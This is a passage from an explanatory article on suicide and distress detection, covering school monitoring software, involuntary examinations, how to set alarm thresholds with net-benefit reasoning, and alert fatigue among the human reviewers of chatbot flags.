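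Gaggle sent the district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two thirds of them to be nonissues, including over 200 that came from homework. That leaves a little over a third that were about something real, roughly three times the precision in the ChatGPT example, though the two figures measure different things. Gaggle also looked for problems such as violence and nudity, and an official can call an alert a nonissue without establishing that the student is fine.

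One student said Gaggle had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". The school called photography students to the principal's office about suspected nudity in their pictures. The software had already deleted the photos, and the students could show they were harmless only because some had kept copies. The district later changed the settings to reduce false alerts.

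Officials in Lawrence also said that Gaggle had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. If there were 50 in the same ten months, about 4% of the alerts would have been about immediate danger. Anne Costello, a school board member, defended the system by saying, "Sometimes you have to look at the trade for the greater good."

Nine current and former students disagreed and sued the district in August 2025. According to Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district sued in federal court for use of AI-powered surveillance*, they allege that the district searches every student's files without any suspicion of wrongdoing. They say that one student had to describe every image in her art portfolio to administrators, and that others waited months to get their work back. They also allege that Gaggle frequently stops students' messages asking for help from reaching teachers,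 counsellors or parents. If that is true, the software could cause those adults to miss crises.

The worst outcomes in the AP investigation followed alleged threats of violence. In August 2023, friends of a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee teased her about her tan and called her Mexican, and she replied with a joke about killing Mexicans. Gaggle flagged the joke, and police arrested her the same morning. Her parents say in a lawsuit that she was interrogated and strip-searched, and that they couldn't speak to her until the next day. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest, 20 days at an alternative school and a psychological evaluation.

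Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, blamed the school, saying it should have treated the joke as a "teachable moment". Tennessee law leaves schools little room to do so, because it requires them to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. The software may have flagged the text correctly, since it did contain a sentence about killing people, but the harm came from treating that sentence as evidence of what the girl intended to do.

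A case involving Snapchat is closer to a chatbot company's position. Snapchat's software detected a private post in which a teenage girl joked about school shootings. The company contacted the FBI, and officers arrested her at school within hours. A technology company usually has only the text, whereas the Tennessee alert went to a school that knew the girl involved, even if that made no difference.

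### Does school monitoring save lives?

The best evidence in favour of monitoring is *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends*, a preprint about another program that schools use to find students at risk of suicide or self-harm. It compares 65 counties that used Beacon for a sustained period with 1,236 control counties. Youth suicide rates in the two groups were similar before the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2021 and 2022, the average rate was 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for region and demographics.

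The method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose both groups start with 6 youth suicides per 100,000 young people a year. The control counties then rise to 6.5 and the Beacon counties fall to 4.8. The estimated effect is the change in the Beacon counties (−1.2) minus the change in the controls (+0.5), or −1.7 per 100,000. The subtraction removes any fixed difference between the groups and anything that affects both equally, such as a national recession.

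The comparison doesn't account for changes that occurred in only one group. Nobody assigned Beacon to counties at random. A district that buys suicide monitoring software may also hire more counsellors or train its teachers to notice distress, and these measures could lower the suicide rate without the software. The pandemic makes the assumption of parallel trends especially doubtful, because schools closed for different lengths of time in different places. Some control counties may also have used Gaggle or Lightspeed, in which case the study partly compares Beacon with its competitors. The preprint acknowledges that "causal inferences are limited".

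The effect also looks too large for software to have caused alone. To prevent a death, the software has to monitor something the student wrote, recognise the danger and lead to a response that works. In the studies that McHugh and colleagues pooled, only about 40% of people who died by suicide had expressed suicidal thoughts when assessed earlier. Suppose the same share of young people who die by suicide had written something recognisable on a school account, and that Beacon flagged 80% of them. Beacon would then have flagged 32% of those who would otherwise have died. The schools' responses would have had to save more than four fifths of those students to lower the suicide rate by 26.4%. Neither trial of crisis prompts suggests that a response could be nearly that effective.

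Monitoring might still save some lives. If schools saved one in ten of those students, the suicide rate would fall by about 3%. In 65 counties with an average of 50,000 young people each, a 3% fall from 6.5 per 100,000 would mean about seven fewer deaths a year. That would be very hard to distinguish from chance, but it would still be a benefit to weigh against the false alarms.

### Police visits and involuntary examinations

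In Polk County, Florida, a district with more than 100,000 students, the school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years. According to Lurye, these led to 72 cases of involuntary hospitalisation under the Baker Act, a state law that lets authorities require a mental health evaluation of someone who poses a risk to themselves or others. That is about one case for every seven alerts.

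It isn't clear how many of those 72 students needed to be examined. The examinations may have saved some of their lives. But the decision to examine someone involuntarily depends on predicting what they might do, and such predictions are often wrong. Among the patients whom Simon and colleagues' models placed in the top 5% for risk, 5.4% attempted suicide within 90 days. Even if the Polk County students' risk was four times as high, only about 16 of the 72 would have attempted suicide within 90 days if they hadn't been examined.

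Involuntary examination may seriously harm students who weren't going to attempt suicide. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told the AP that a very high number of children who go through it remember it as "really traumatic and damaging" and not as something that helped. Boyd spoke as an advocate and didn't cite a figure, so it is hard to say how common such experiences are. His point also applies to children who were suicidal. Showing a banner to someone who was correctly flagged does almost no harm, but a forced examination can harm the person it is meant to protect, so its benefit has to be large enough to make up for that.

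A system can miss most of the people it is looking for and still impose its most intrusive response on dozens of others. The district's alerts probably missed most of the students in distress. There were nearly 500 alerts in four years, or about 125 a year. If only 1% of the district's students had serious suicidal thoughts in a year, that would be at least 1,000 students, so the alerts could have reached no more than about an eighth of them. This count may leave out alerts that went to school staff without involving the safety programme.

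The evidence on police visits is thinner. Elizabeth Laird of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told the AP that monitoring has made police a routine presence in students' lives, including at home. The AP's investigation describes individual arrests but doesn't report how often officers went to check on a student in distress or how those visits ended. Without those numbers, nobody can work out how many people a policy of sending police would harm for each person it saved.

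Fear of hospitalisation or a police visit can keep people from seeking help, so some of the harm falls on people who never meet an officer. Jaroszewski and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 40% of suicidal callers to crisis lines named fear of hospitalisation as a barrier to getting help. Koko tried to ease the similar fear of a call to the police with an extra prompt, which told users that helplines send the police or other emergency services in fewer than 1% of cases.

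## Where should the alarm threshold be set?

Suppose a detector estimates that a user has a 5% chance of being suicidal. Whether the company should respond depends on how much good the response does if she is suicidal (B) and how much harm it does if she isn't (H). B counts only the good that the response adds, minus any harm it does to someone who is suicidal.

If the probability is p, responding brings an average benefit of p × B and an average harm of (1 − p) × H. It is worthwhile when p × B is larger than (1 − p) × H, which rearranges to

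p > H ÷ (H + B)

Only the ratio of B to H matters, so nobody has to put a price on a life. Three assumed ratios give very different cut-offs:

| Response | Assumed benefit | Respond if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| Helpline banner | B = 1,000H | 0.1% |
| Human review | B = 100H | 1% |
| Police visit | B = 2H | 33% |

These ratios are only illustrations, because there is too little evidence on what each response achieves to measure them. Under these ratios, the user with a 5% chance of being a true case would get a banner and a human review but no police visit, and so would the flagged users in the ChatGPT example, whose chance is 12%.

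For the banner, the cut-off is lower than the base rate of 0.15%. Showing it to every ChatGPT user would therefore do more good than showing it to nobody. Showing it only to flagged users would be better still, since an unflagged user has about a 0.015% chance of being a true case.

The ratio can also be worked out from the threshold. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* describes a patient who opts for treatment at a 5% risk of disease, which implies that the patient considers untreated disease 19 times worse than unnecessary treatment. A chatbot company that sent conversations to reviewers only when the probability of distress was above 90% would be acting as if an unneeded review did nine times as much harm as a needed one did good.

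### The cut-off is for the least certain flag

The rule gives the lowest probability at which to respond. If the detector's scores are calibrated, meaning that 5% of the people who score 5% are true cases, the precision of the whole flagged group should be higher than this threshold. Precision is then the average probability across everyone flagged. At a threshold of 1%, for example, everyone flagged has at least a 1% chance of being a true case, and some have a much higher one.

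Kessler, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization*, published figures that show the difference. They built a model to predict which American veterans would die by suicide in the year after leaving a psychiatric hospital. The last column below follows from their results:

| Patients flagged | Share of suicides caught | Precision of the whole group | Precision among the patients added at this step |
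|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% by risk | 22% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Top 10% | 35% | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Top 20% | 55% | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| Top 60% | 90% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Suppose a follow-up programme is worthwhile for patients whose risk is above 0.3%. The hospital should then set its cut-off somewhere between the top 20% and the top 60% of patients by risk. Enrolling the whole top 60% would be too many, even though that group's overall precision is 0.4%, because the patients added between 20% and 60% have an average risk of only 0.2%. Similarly, a company that lowered its alarm threshold until overall precision fell to the minimum worthwhile risk would flag too many people.

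### Net benefit

To compare detectors, or thresholds for the same detector, one can add up the good and harm across everyone screened:

net benefit = (true positives ÷ n) − (false positives ÷ n) × (H ÷ B)

Here n is the number of people screened. The result is in units of true positives, with a deduction for each false positive. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives the same formula with p ÷ (1 − p) in place of H ÷ B, where p is the cut-off. The two are equal, so choosing a cut-off also sets the weight for false positives.

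The table applies the formula to a million ChatGPT users. It compares the usual detector with the less sensitive but more specific one from the earlier discussion of precision:

| Response | 90% sensitivity, 99% specificity | 50% sensitivity, 99.9% specificity | Respond to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpline banner | 1,340 | 750 | 500 |
| Human review | 1,250 | 740 | −8,500 |
| Police visit | −3,600 | 250 | −498,000 |

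Responding to nobody scores zero. The unit in each row is the benefit of one correct response of that row's kind, so scores can be compared within a row but not between rows.

The second detector has better precision, 43% against 12%, but it is the worse choice for banners and human review because it misses too many people. It becomes the better choice only when B is less than about 15 times H. A company with several response levels may therefore want several thresholds, or even several detectors.

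### Where to stop on the curve

Lowering the alarm threshold raises both sensitivity and the false positive rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the first against the second. It usually starts steeply, because the highest scores are mostly true cases, and flattens as the detector flags less certain cases.

Net benefit can also be written in terms of these two rates:

net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − false positive rate × (1 − prevalence) × (H ÷ B)

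At the best threshold, a tiny further reduction adds as much benefit as harm. This happens where the slope of the curve is

slope = (H ÷ B) × (1 − prevalence) ÷ prevalence

At ChatGPT's prevalence of 0.15%, the slope is 0.67 for the banner, 6.7 for human review and 333 for a police visit. For human review, the company should keep lowering the threshold as long as each additional percentage point in the false positive rate adds more than 6.7 points of sensitivity. For a police visit, an increase of a tenth of a point in the false positive rate would have to add 33 points of sensitivity.

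Many medical researchers avoid choosing a ratio by using Youden's index, which sets the threshold where sensitivity plus specificity is highest. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) showed that this method still implies a ratio. The threshold always falls where the slope is 1, which implies that B ÷ H equals (1 − prevalence) ÷ prevalence. A missed case therefore counts as three times as bad as a false alarm at a prevalence of 25%, but only a third as bad at 75%. On ChatGPT, a missed case would count as 666 times as bad, whether the response was a banner or a police visit. Smits thought it unlikely that an oncologist would value a missed lung cancer differently in men and women just because the disease is more common in men.

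### Five prompts, five thresholds

A language model used as a detector may not output a score, in which case the wording of its instructions sets the threshold.

Researchers gave one language model five prompts, each telling it to be more sensitive than the last, and tested it on 200 segments of real conversations from a mental health chatbot. Five clinicians had labelled the segments independently. As the prompts became more sensitive, the share of true cases the model missed fell from 87% to 0%, while the false positive rate rose. The second most sensitive prompt missed 1.1%. Many of the model's errors were on segments where the clinicians disagreed with each other.

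A sensitivity of 98.9% would correspond to one miss in about 90 cases. If so, nearly half the segments were true cases, and the last prompt caught one more case. With zero misses in 90 cases, the true miss rate could still be about 3%.

Whether it is worth going from 98.9% to 100% sensitivity depends on the response. Among a million ChatGPT users, 1,500 of them true cases, the increase would catch about 16 more people. If B is 100H, this justifies up to about 1,650 more unneeded reviews, or a rise of less than 0.2 percentage points in the false positive rate. If the rate rose by five percentage points, reviewers would have to read about 50,000 more conversations to find those 16 people.

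Changing the model can move the threshold too. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), three language models checked the same 3,000 items for signs of a crisis. Claude flagged 16.2% of them, Gemini 12.0% and GPT-5 10.7%, although all three agreed on about 93% of the items. A company that upgrades its model without retesting the prompt may unintentionally get many more or many fewer flags.

### A clinic that chose its ratio openly

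Few developers of distress detectors publish the ratio behind their threshold. Swaminathan and colleagues did so for the detector at Cerebral, an online mental health provider. They asked six clinicians, business leaders and data scientists how many false flags they would be willing to review to avoid missing one crisis, and the group settled on 20 after discussing their answers.

A ratio of 20 gives a cut-off of 1 ÷ 21, or 4.8%. The team used 1% instead, because it searched for the threshold with the lowest total penalty on its labelled messages, counting 1 for each false flag and 20 for each missed crisis. With perfectly calibrated scores, the two methods would give the same answer.

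On the test set, where a third of the messages were crises, this threshold did slightly worse than flagging every message. The published rates imply 284 false flags and two missed crises. With each missed crisis counted as 20 false flags, the total is equivalent to 324 false flags, compared with 323 for flagging every message.

In live use the detector did far better. It raised about 270 false flags and missed 17 crises, for a total penalty of about 610. Flagging nothing would have given a penalty of more than 10,600, and flagging every message about 102,000. With the study's higher count of missed crises, the detector's penalty would still be about 1,090.

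The staff had been willing to read 20 false flags for each crisis but had to read only about one for every two crises. The team could have lowered the threshold further, but only about 13 of the missed crises had passed the keyword filter and reached the model. At 20 false flags per crisis, catching all 13 would have justified at most 260 more. Dropping the filter would not have been worthwhile, since it removed at least 3,300 harmless messages for every crisis it removed.

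The ratio of 20 is specific to this clinic. Cerebral's staff would eventually have seen the unflagged crises through the usual channels, so the benefit of a flag was mainly speed. The daily median time for a crisis specialist to look at a message was between 8 and 13 minutes, compared with an average of more than nine hours before the detector was introduced. A false flag mainly wasted a specialist's time. The survey didn't include patients, who might also have counted the loss of privacy as a harm.

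### How precise does a suicide prediction have to be?

Ross, Zuromski and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, estimated how much precision a prediction model needs for its health benefits to justify its cost. They simulated American adults with a primary care doctor. A model flagged some of them for a short assessment, followed by an offer of either follow-up phone calls or cognitive behavioural therapy. A programme counted as cost-effective if it cost the health system no more than $150,000 for each additional year of life in full health.

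| | Follow-up calls | Therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost per patient | $96 | $1,088 |
| Assumed reduction in suicide attempts | 17% | 53% |
| Sensitivity needed at 95% specificity | 17% | 36% |
| Precision needed for attempts | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| Precision needed for deaths | 0.07% | 0.2% |

So a programme of calls could be cost-effective even if more than 99% of the patients it targeted would never have attempted suicide. Therapy prevents more attempts but costs much more, so it needs about twice the precision. When Ross and colleagues halved the assumed effect of the calls, the precision needed for attempts doubled to 1.6%, as the threshold rule predicts when B halves. They noted that doctors already offer blood thinners to patients with an irregular heartbeat whose yearly risk of stroke is between 0.6% and 2%.

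Several existing models have a precision of 2% to 6% for attempts, so they meet these requirements. But most of the evidence that calls and therapy work comes from people who went to an emergency department, often after an attempt, and they may respond quite differently from people flagged by software. The analysis also left out possible harms such as stigma because data were lacking, so H was mostly the cost of staff and patients' time. Ross and colleagues recommended pilot programmes and thought it was too early for large-scale use.

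The 12% precision in the ChatGPT example refers to signs of suicidal intent, not suicide attempts. If one in ten of the correctly flagged users went on to attempt suicide, precision for attempts would be 1.2%, which would be enough for the calls but not for the therapy.

An economic model of another tool, OxMIS, supports the same conclusion. OxMIS estimates the risk of suicide for people with severe mental illness. According to Seyedsalehi and Fazel, using it in England with a threshold of 1% could save money and slightly improve patients' health.

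Critics of suicide prediction say its low precision would subject many patients to "excessive intrusion or coercion". Kessler, who also worked on the study by Ross, and colleagues replied that the right measure is net benefit, which can be positive at very low precision if an unneeded response does little harm. Their example is statins, which doctors prescribe to middle-aged adults with mildly raised cholesterol. Only about 0.75% of these adults would develop cardiovascular disease in a given year, and it takes nearly 500 person-years of treatment to prevent one case.

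By this argument, low precision alone isn't a reason to reject a detector. Whether a particular detector has a positive net benefit also depends on whether the response to its alarms works. Kessler and colleagues acknowledged that they had no evidence that their proposed follow-up programme would prevent suicides.

### When people disagree about the costs

The threshold depends on the ratio chosen, and there is no neutral way to settle which ratio is right. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a study of radiotherapy, says that nobody can measure the two values in most medical applications. Seyedsalehi and Fazel argue that no single threshold suits everyone. For example, a clinician might reasonably set a higher threshold for admitting a patient who has plenty of support at home.

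Decision curve analysis handles disagreement about the ratio by calculating net benefit across a range of plausible values. Often the disagreement doesn't affect which policy is best. In the ChatGPT example, responding only to flagged users is better than responding to nobody if B is more than about 7.4 times H, and better than responding to everyone if B is less than about 6,600 times H. Someone who puts the ratio for human review at 20 and someone who puts it at 1,000 would therefore both recommend responding only to flagged users.

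The disagreement changes the decision about police visits. Under the formula, the company should send officers to none of the flagged users if the ratio is 2. If the ratio is 20, the cut-off falls to 4.8% and the company should send officers to all 13.6 million.

People may prefer caution even after seeing its drawbacks. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, a revision of a mental health chatbot's guardrail raised the share of borderline test prompts it blocked from 6% to 16%. Most of the increase came from cases where the system couldn't extract the facts it needed and blocked the reply by default. The researchers raised this drawback with the clinicians who had helped design the rules, and the clinicians kept the default.

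### When each false alarm makes the others worse

The net benefit formula gives every false alarm the same weight, whether it is the first of the day or the thousandth. If reviewers become less attentive as false alarms accumulate, each additional false alarm also makes them more likely to miss the true cases already flagged for review.

Suppose the reviewers in the ChatGPT example handle 1.62 million true cases a week, and each additional million flags makes them overlook another 1% of those cases, or 16,200 people. Those million flags must then contain at least 16,200 true cases to offset that loss, and more to justify the unneeded reviews. If B is 100H, the cut-off rises from 1% to about 2.6%.

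This is a problem for a threshold chosen by considering each person separately. But a company can still use net benefit if it estimates how many true cases get a useful response at each volume of alerts, and counts only those as true positives. That is harder than testing the detector on labelled messages, because the company has to observe how reviewers behave under different workloads.

### Harms that may not be open to trade

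Some people may accept every number in the net benefit calculation and still reject it, because a person who has given no reason for a police visit may have a claim to be left alone that a benefit to strangers can't outweigh. The more specific detector in the net benefit table has a positive score for police visits. Using it on ChatGPT would send officers to 2.1 million people a week, 1.2 million of whom would have shown no sign of suicidal intent. The score is still positive because the benefit to the other 900,000 is counted as larger than the harm to the 1.2 million.

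A defender of the rule could answer that it doesn't sacrifice anyone for others, because each flagged user has a 43% chance of being a true case and so can expect to gain on average. This is a good argument for statins, because a patient doesn't know whether he is one of the few who will benefit, and he can refuse the pill. But a user who was quoting a song usually knows that she isn't suicidal, even though the company doesn't, and nobody asks her before the police arrive.

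The comparison with statins therefore supports banners and offers of help much better than it supports compulsion. One way to respect the objection is to decide first which responses a company may make without the user's consent, and then apply the threshold rule only to those. An alert would be easier to justify if users agreed to it in advance, as they do with ChatGPT's Trusted Contact. Under a strict ban on police visits, some people may die whom a visit would have saved.

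*Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors*, a study of suicide prediction from health records, reaches a similar policy without relying on rights. It argues that involuntary psychiatric holds should not be based on such models, given their low precision and the potential for harm, but that low-risk responses may still be useful. It also warns that a police "wellness" check may harm some groups more than others, so a single value of H could be wrong for many people.

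### Letting staff numbers set the threshold

In practice, the number of available reviewers often determines the threshold, as it did in Slingshot's audit of the therapy chatbot Ash. *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models*, a study of alerts for end-of-life care, based its threshold on the share of patients who would trigger an alert, because standard net benefit analysis leaves out limits on staff.

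*From Sentiment to Signal*, a 2026 paper on intensive care, proposes that the clinical team agree on an alert budget before anyone trains the model. In its example, software scores each patient in a 20-bed unit six times a day, producing 120 scores. If 5% of the scores trigger an alert, staff get six alerts a day. If they will tolerate only two, the alert rate can't exceed 1.7%. If they also require at least one alert in three to be useful, the model shouldn't go into use unless its precision is at least 33%.

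A chatbot company would start with how many conversations its reviewers can read. If 5,000 reviewers each work 40 hours a week and spend five minutes on each conversation, they can read 2.4 million a week. The company would send them the 2.4 million with the highest scores, and the threshold would be the lowest score in that group.

This makes good use of the available staff, but it doesn't show whether there are enough of them. If the last conversations on the list each have a 20% chance of being true cases, the company is acting as if B were only four times H. If it believes B is 100 times H, it should hire more people, since the next reviewer would read 480 conversations a week and find up to 96 true cases.

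*A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes a more explicit way to choose the threshold. The developers show the clinical team a table with the number of alerts, the precision and the sensitivity at several thresholds, and the team picks one. The table lets the people who will answer the alerts see what they are agreeing to, but it doesn't replace a decision about B and H.

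A limited staff can also choose between watching many people briefly and a few people for longer. Kessler and colleagues compared three programmes that would need the same staff time. If all were equally effective, following the 10% of patients at highest risk for six months would save slightly more lives than following the top 20% for three months, and clearly more than following the top 60% for one month.

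### When distress becomes more or less common

A change in prevalence doesn't alter the cut-off in the threshold rule, because H and B stay the same. When Ross and colleagues halved or doubled the suicide risk in their simulated population, follow-up calls still needed a precision of about 0.8% for attempts. But the sensitivity needed at 95% specificity rose to 34% when the risk was halved and fell to 8% when it was doubled.

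What changes is the meaning of a score. If the detector's likelihood ratios stay the same, the correction is

new odds for a score = old odds × (new odds of distress ÷ old odds of distress)

Cerebral's detector was trained on messages of which about a third were crises, but in live use only about 0.5% were. A score of 50% that was accurate on the training data would mean a probability of only about 1% on live messages. The actual error was smaller, and the published calibration figures suggest that the detector's odds were about four times too high on live messages. Swaminathan and colleagues accepted this because inflated scores lead to more false flags, not more missed crises, and they had already decided that a missed crisis was 20 times worse than a false flag.

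Moving a detector the other way, to a population with more true cases, is more dangerous. Suppose a company calibrates a detector on a general chatbot, where 0.15% of users are true cases, and then uses it in a therapy app, where 1% are. A therapy app user with a score of 0.3% has about a 2% chance of being a true case. She should get a human review because her real chance is above the 1% cut-off, but the detector won't flag her because her score is below it.

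A change in prevalence is hard to detect from the number of flags alone. If the number of ChatGPT users showing suicidal intent doubled in a week, the usual detector's flags would rise only from 13.6 million to 15.2 million, because most flags are false alarms that would have occurred anyway. Precision would rise from 12% to 21%, so a company that regularly has people check a sample of its flags would be more likely to notice. If the company had only enough reviewers for the usual 13.6 million flags, 1.6 million would go unread in a week when flags were more likely than usual to be right.

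## How do false alarms wear down the people who respond?

A flag that needs a human response does nothing until someone acts on it. The share of crises that get a response is therefore

crises answered = sensitivity × probability that the responder acts

The second term is the chance that a responder acts on a flag when the crisis is real. Suppose a detector catches 80% of crises and responders act on 90% of those, so they answer 72% of all crises. The company then lowers the threshold, which raises sensitivity to 95% but also produces many more false alarms. If responders now act on only 50% of the flagged crises, they answer about 48% of the total. For every 1,000 people in crisis, the detector flags 150 more, but about 245 fewer get a response. The change would have been worthwhile only if responders had kept acting on more than 76% of flagged crises.

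These numbers are invented, and it is hard to know how far the response rate really falls. People use "alert fatigue" for several different problems. Responders may stop believing the alarm, have too many alarms to answer, or overlook a real crisis because almost everything they read is harmless.

### Losing belief in the alarm

In the experiments behind his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied how false alarms lead people to lose belief in warnings. He thought that false alarms do harm only because people remember them. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) reports that hazard warnings with a high false alarm ratio become less effective over time at getting people to act early.

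People react differently to false alarms. Nautilus describes the town of Carnation, where a dam warning siren has repeatedly gone off by mistake. One resident said she would still feel a rush of panic if it sounded again, but would wait to find out whether it was real. Another drove to the evacuation site every time.

*Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995) measured the effect in a laboratory, where 138 students received alarms while working on a demanding task. Of these alarms, 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded at roughly the rate at which the alarms were true, a pattern known as probability matching. The other 10% responded to all of the alarms or none.

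If responders match perfectly and can't tell true flags from false ones, the chance that they act on a real crisis equals the detector's precision. The formula then becomes

crises answered = sensitivity × precision

In the ChatGPT example, the detector with 90% sensitivity has a precision of 12%, so responders would answer 11% of crises. The alternative with 50% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity has a precision of 43%, so responders would answer 21% and help about twice as many people.

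That calculation is pessimistic because responders can often check whether an alarm is real. Researchers tested this in four laboratory experiments with 256 participants. When at most half of the alarms were true and participants had no way to check them, most participants ignored many of them. When they could check, they ignored far fewer, even if checking took effort. The workload from their other tasks also affected how they responded.

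How people respond to warnings doesn't always depend on how reliable the warnings are. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver*, people looking for hazards in road scenes ignored both the more reliable and the less reliable warnings. The paper also cites driving simulator studies in which compliance stayed about the same at different false alarm rates. So a detector's precision alone isn't enough to calculate a reviewer's response rate.

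### Setting a threshold for people who may not listen

Roulston and Smith, in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, calculated how falling compliance changes the best threshold for a weather warning. They began with the fable. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, a false alarm costs $60. If a wolf would eat three sheep worth $200 each, ignoring a real alarm costs $600. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf exceeds 10%, even though up to 90% of his alarms could be false. This is the same kind of cut-off as the earlier threshold rule, and it assumes that the villagers always come.

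Roulston and Smith then assumed that people comply less when the threshold is lower. In their simplest case, the share of warnings people act on equals the threshold, every forecast probability from 0 to 100% is equally common, and acting costs almost nothing. A threshold of t then gives a warning for 1 − t² of the events, so people respond to t × (1 − t²) of them:

| Warn above | Events with a warning | Warnings people act on | Events answered |
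|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 91% | 30% | 27% |
| 58% | 66% | 58% | 38% |
| 90% | 19% | 90% | 17% |

The best threshold is 1 ÷ √3, or about 58%. If people always complied, the best threshold would be close to zero. Britain's severe weather service used a threshold of 60% for its early warnings, and Roulston and Smith suggested that imperfect compliance might justify a threshold that high.

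Raising the threshold helps much less when events are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms, reducing the expected cost by less than 5% in the model. Such people act only on near-certain warnings, which forecasters can rarely give for rare events. Even the rarest events in the model had an average probability of about 10%, compared with 0.15% in the ChatGPT example. If reviewers have completely lost faith in a distress detector, raising the threshold may do little good unless the detector also gets better at separating true cases from false ones.

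### Too many alarms to answer

A responder can believe every alarm and still not have time for them all. The earlier team of 5,000 reviewers can read 2.4 million conversations a week. If the detector sends them 10% more than that, 240,000 conversations are waiting after one week. Even if the team works around the clock and reads the oldest first, a new flag then waits about 17 hours, and after four weeks it waits almost three days. By comparison, OpenAI aims to finish its Trusted Contact reviews in under an hour.

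The queue would grow just as fast if every flag were correct. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* describes how the University of Michigan paused its automated alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. COVID-19 had begun filling the hospital a few weeks earlier. The new mix of patients may have made the software less accurate, but according to the paper, even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are short.

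Attention can also fall before a queue forms. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports that Ancker and colleagues found that the more alerts clinicians got during a patient's visit, the less attention they gave to each one. The finding is a correlation, and patients who trigger many alerts may also be the most complicated to treat.

Seyedsalehi and Fazel accept that the low precision of suicide prediction could cause alarm fatigue. Even a phone call that doesn't harm the flagged patient takes up a nurse's time, and another patient may have to wait.

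### Overlooking what is rarely there

People also miss rare things that are right in front of them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 by asking non-experts to look for tools in cluttered images resembling luggage X-rays. The participants could look at each image for as long as they liked. When the share of images containing a tool fell from 50% to 1%, the share of tools they missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. (Wolfe's own later account, *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, puts the lower figure at 2% of about 2,000 images.)

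Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. The radiologists had agreed to take part but didn't know which cases were tests. Cancer remained rare, at about 1% of everything they read, and they missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 test cases in one sitting, where half had cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in the clinic were found by all six. The comparison is imperfect because the second reading was obviously an experiment and no patient's care depended on it.

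The most likely explanation is that people demand more evidence before they report something rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift of this kind, but no reliable change in how well people could tell targets from other objects. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can be a sign that weaker results went unpublished.

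Inattention and haste may also contribute. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) compared targets that appeared 10% of the time with ones that appeared 50% of the time in an experiment with 60 people, and concluded that mind wandering was the main reason people missed the rarer ones. Other researchers found that people caught their own mistakes when they could correct their last answer, so some had probably seen the target but responded too quickly.

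For a reviewer who reads only flagged conversations, the prevalence of real crises equals the detector's precision. In the ChatGPT example that is 12% rather than 0.15%, which makes the reviewer's job much easier. A detector with 43% precision would make it easier still. But if reviewers missed 30% of real crises instead of 12%, as the radiologists did, they would dismiss about 290,000 more people in crisis a week.

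People who check random conversations for missed crises have a much harder task. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study of a game in which players look for illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) found that each tenfold drop in frequency reduced the detection rate by about the same number of percentage points. If clinicians auditing a random sample of chats miss rare cases in the same way, the detector will look more sensitive than it is.

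However, reading text for signs of distress is more like sorting things into categories than looking for a knife in a suitcase, and in sorting tasks the effect can reverse. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which participants, who got no feedback, began to apply a category more broadly as it became rarer. A reviewer who seldom sees a clear crisis might therefore start to treat ordinary sadness as one. Feedback after every answer pushes people towards missing rare cases instead, and many of the laboratory studies provided it. A chat reviewer may never find out what happened to a user whose flag she dismissed, so those studies may overstate how often reviewers miss crises.

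### What an overridden alert means

Hospitals have the most data on how professionals respond to automated alerts. Prescribing software, for example, warns doctors when two drugs may interact badly. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of these alerts. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

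A high override rate doesn't prove alert fatigue, because if only a fifth of alerts were worth acting on, a perfect clinician would override 80% of them. The important figure is the share of overrides that were mistakes, for which O'Sullivan and colleagues found estimates from 3.2% to more than 90%. Only five of the studies examined what happened to patients.

Clinicians who override an alert may still deal with the problem in another way. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, clinicians overrode 59.6% of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in people with kidney disease. The most common reason they gave was that they would measure the blood pressure again.

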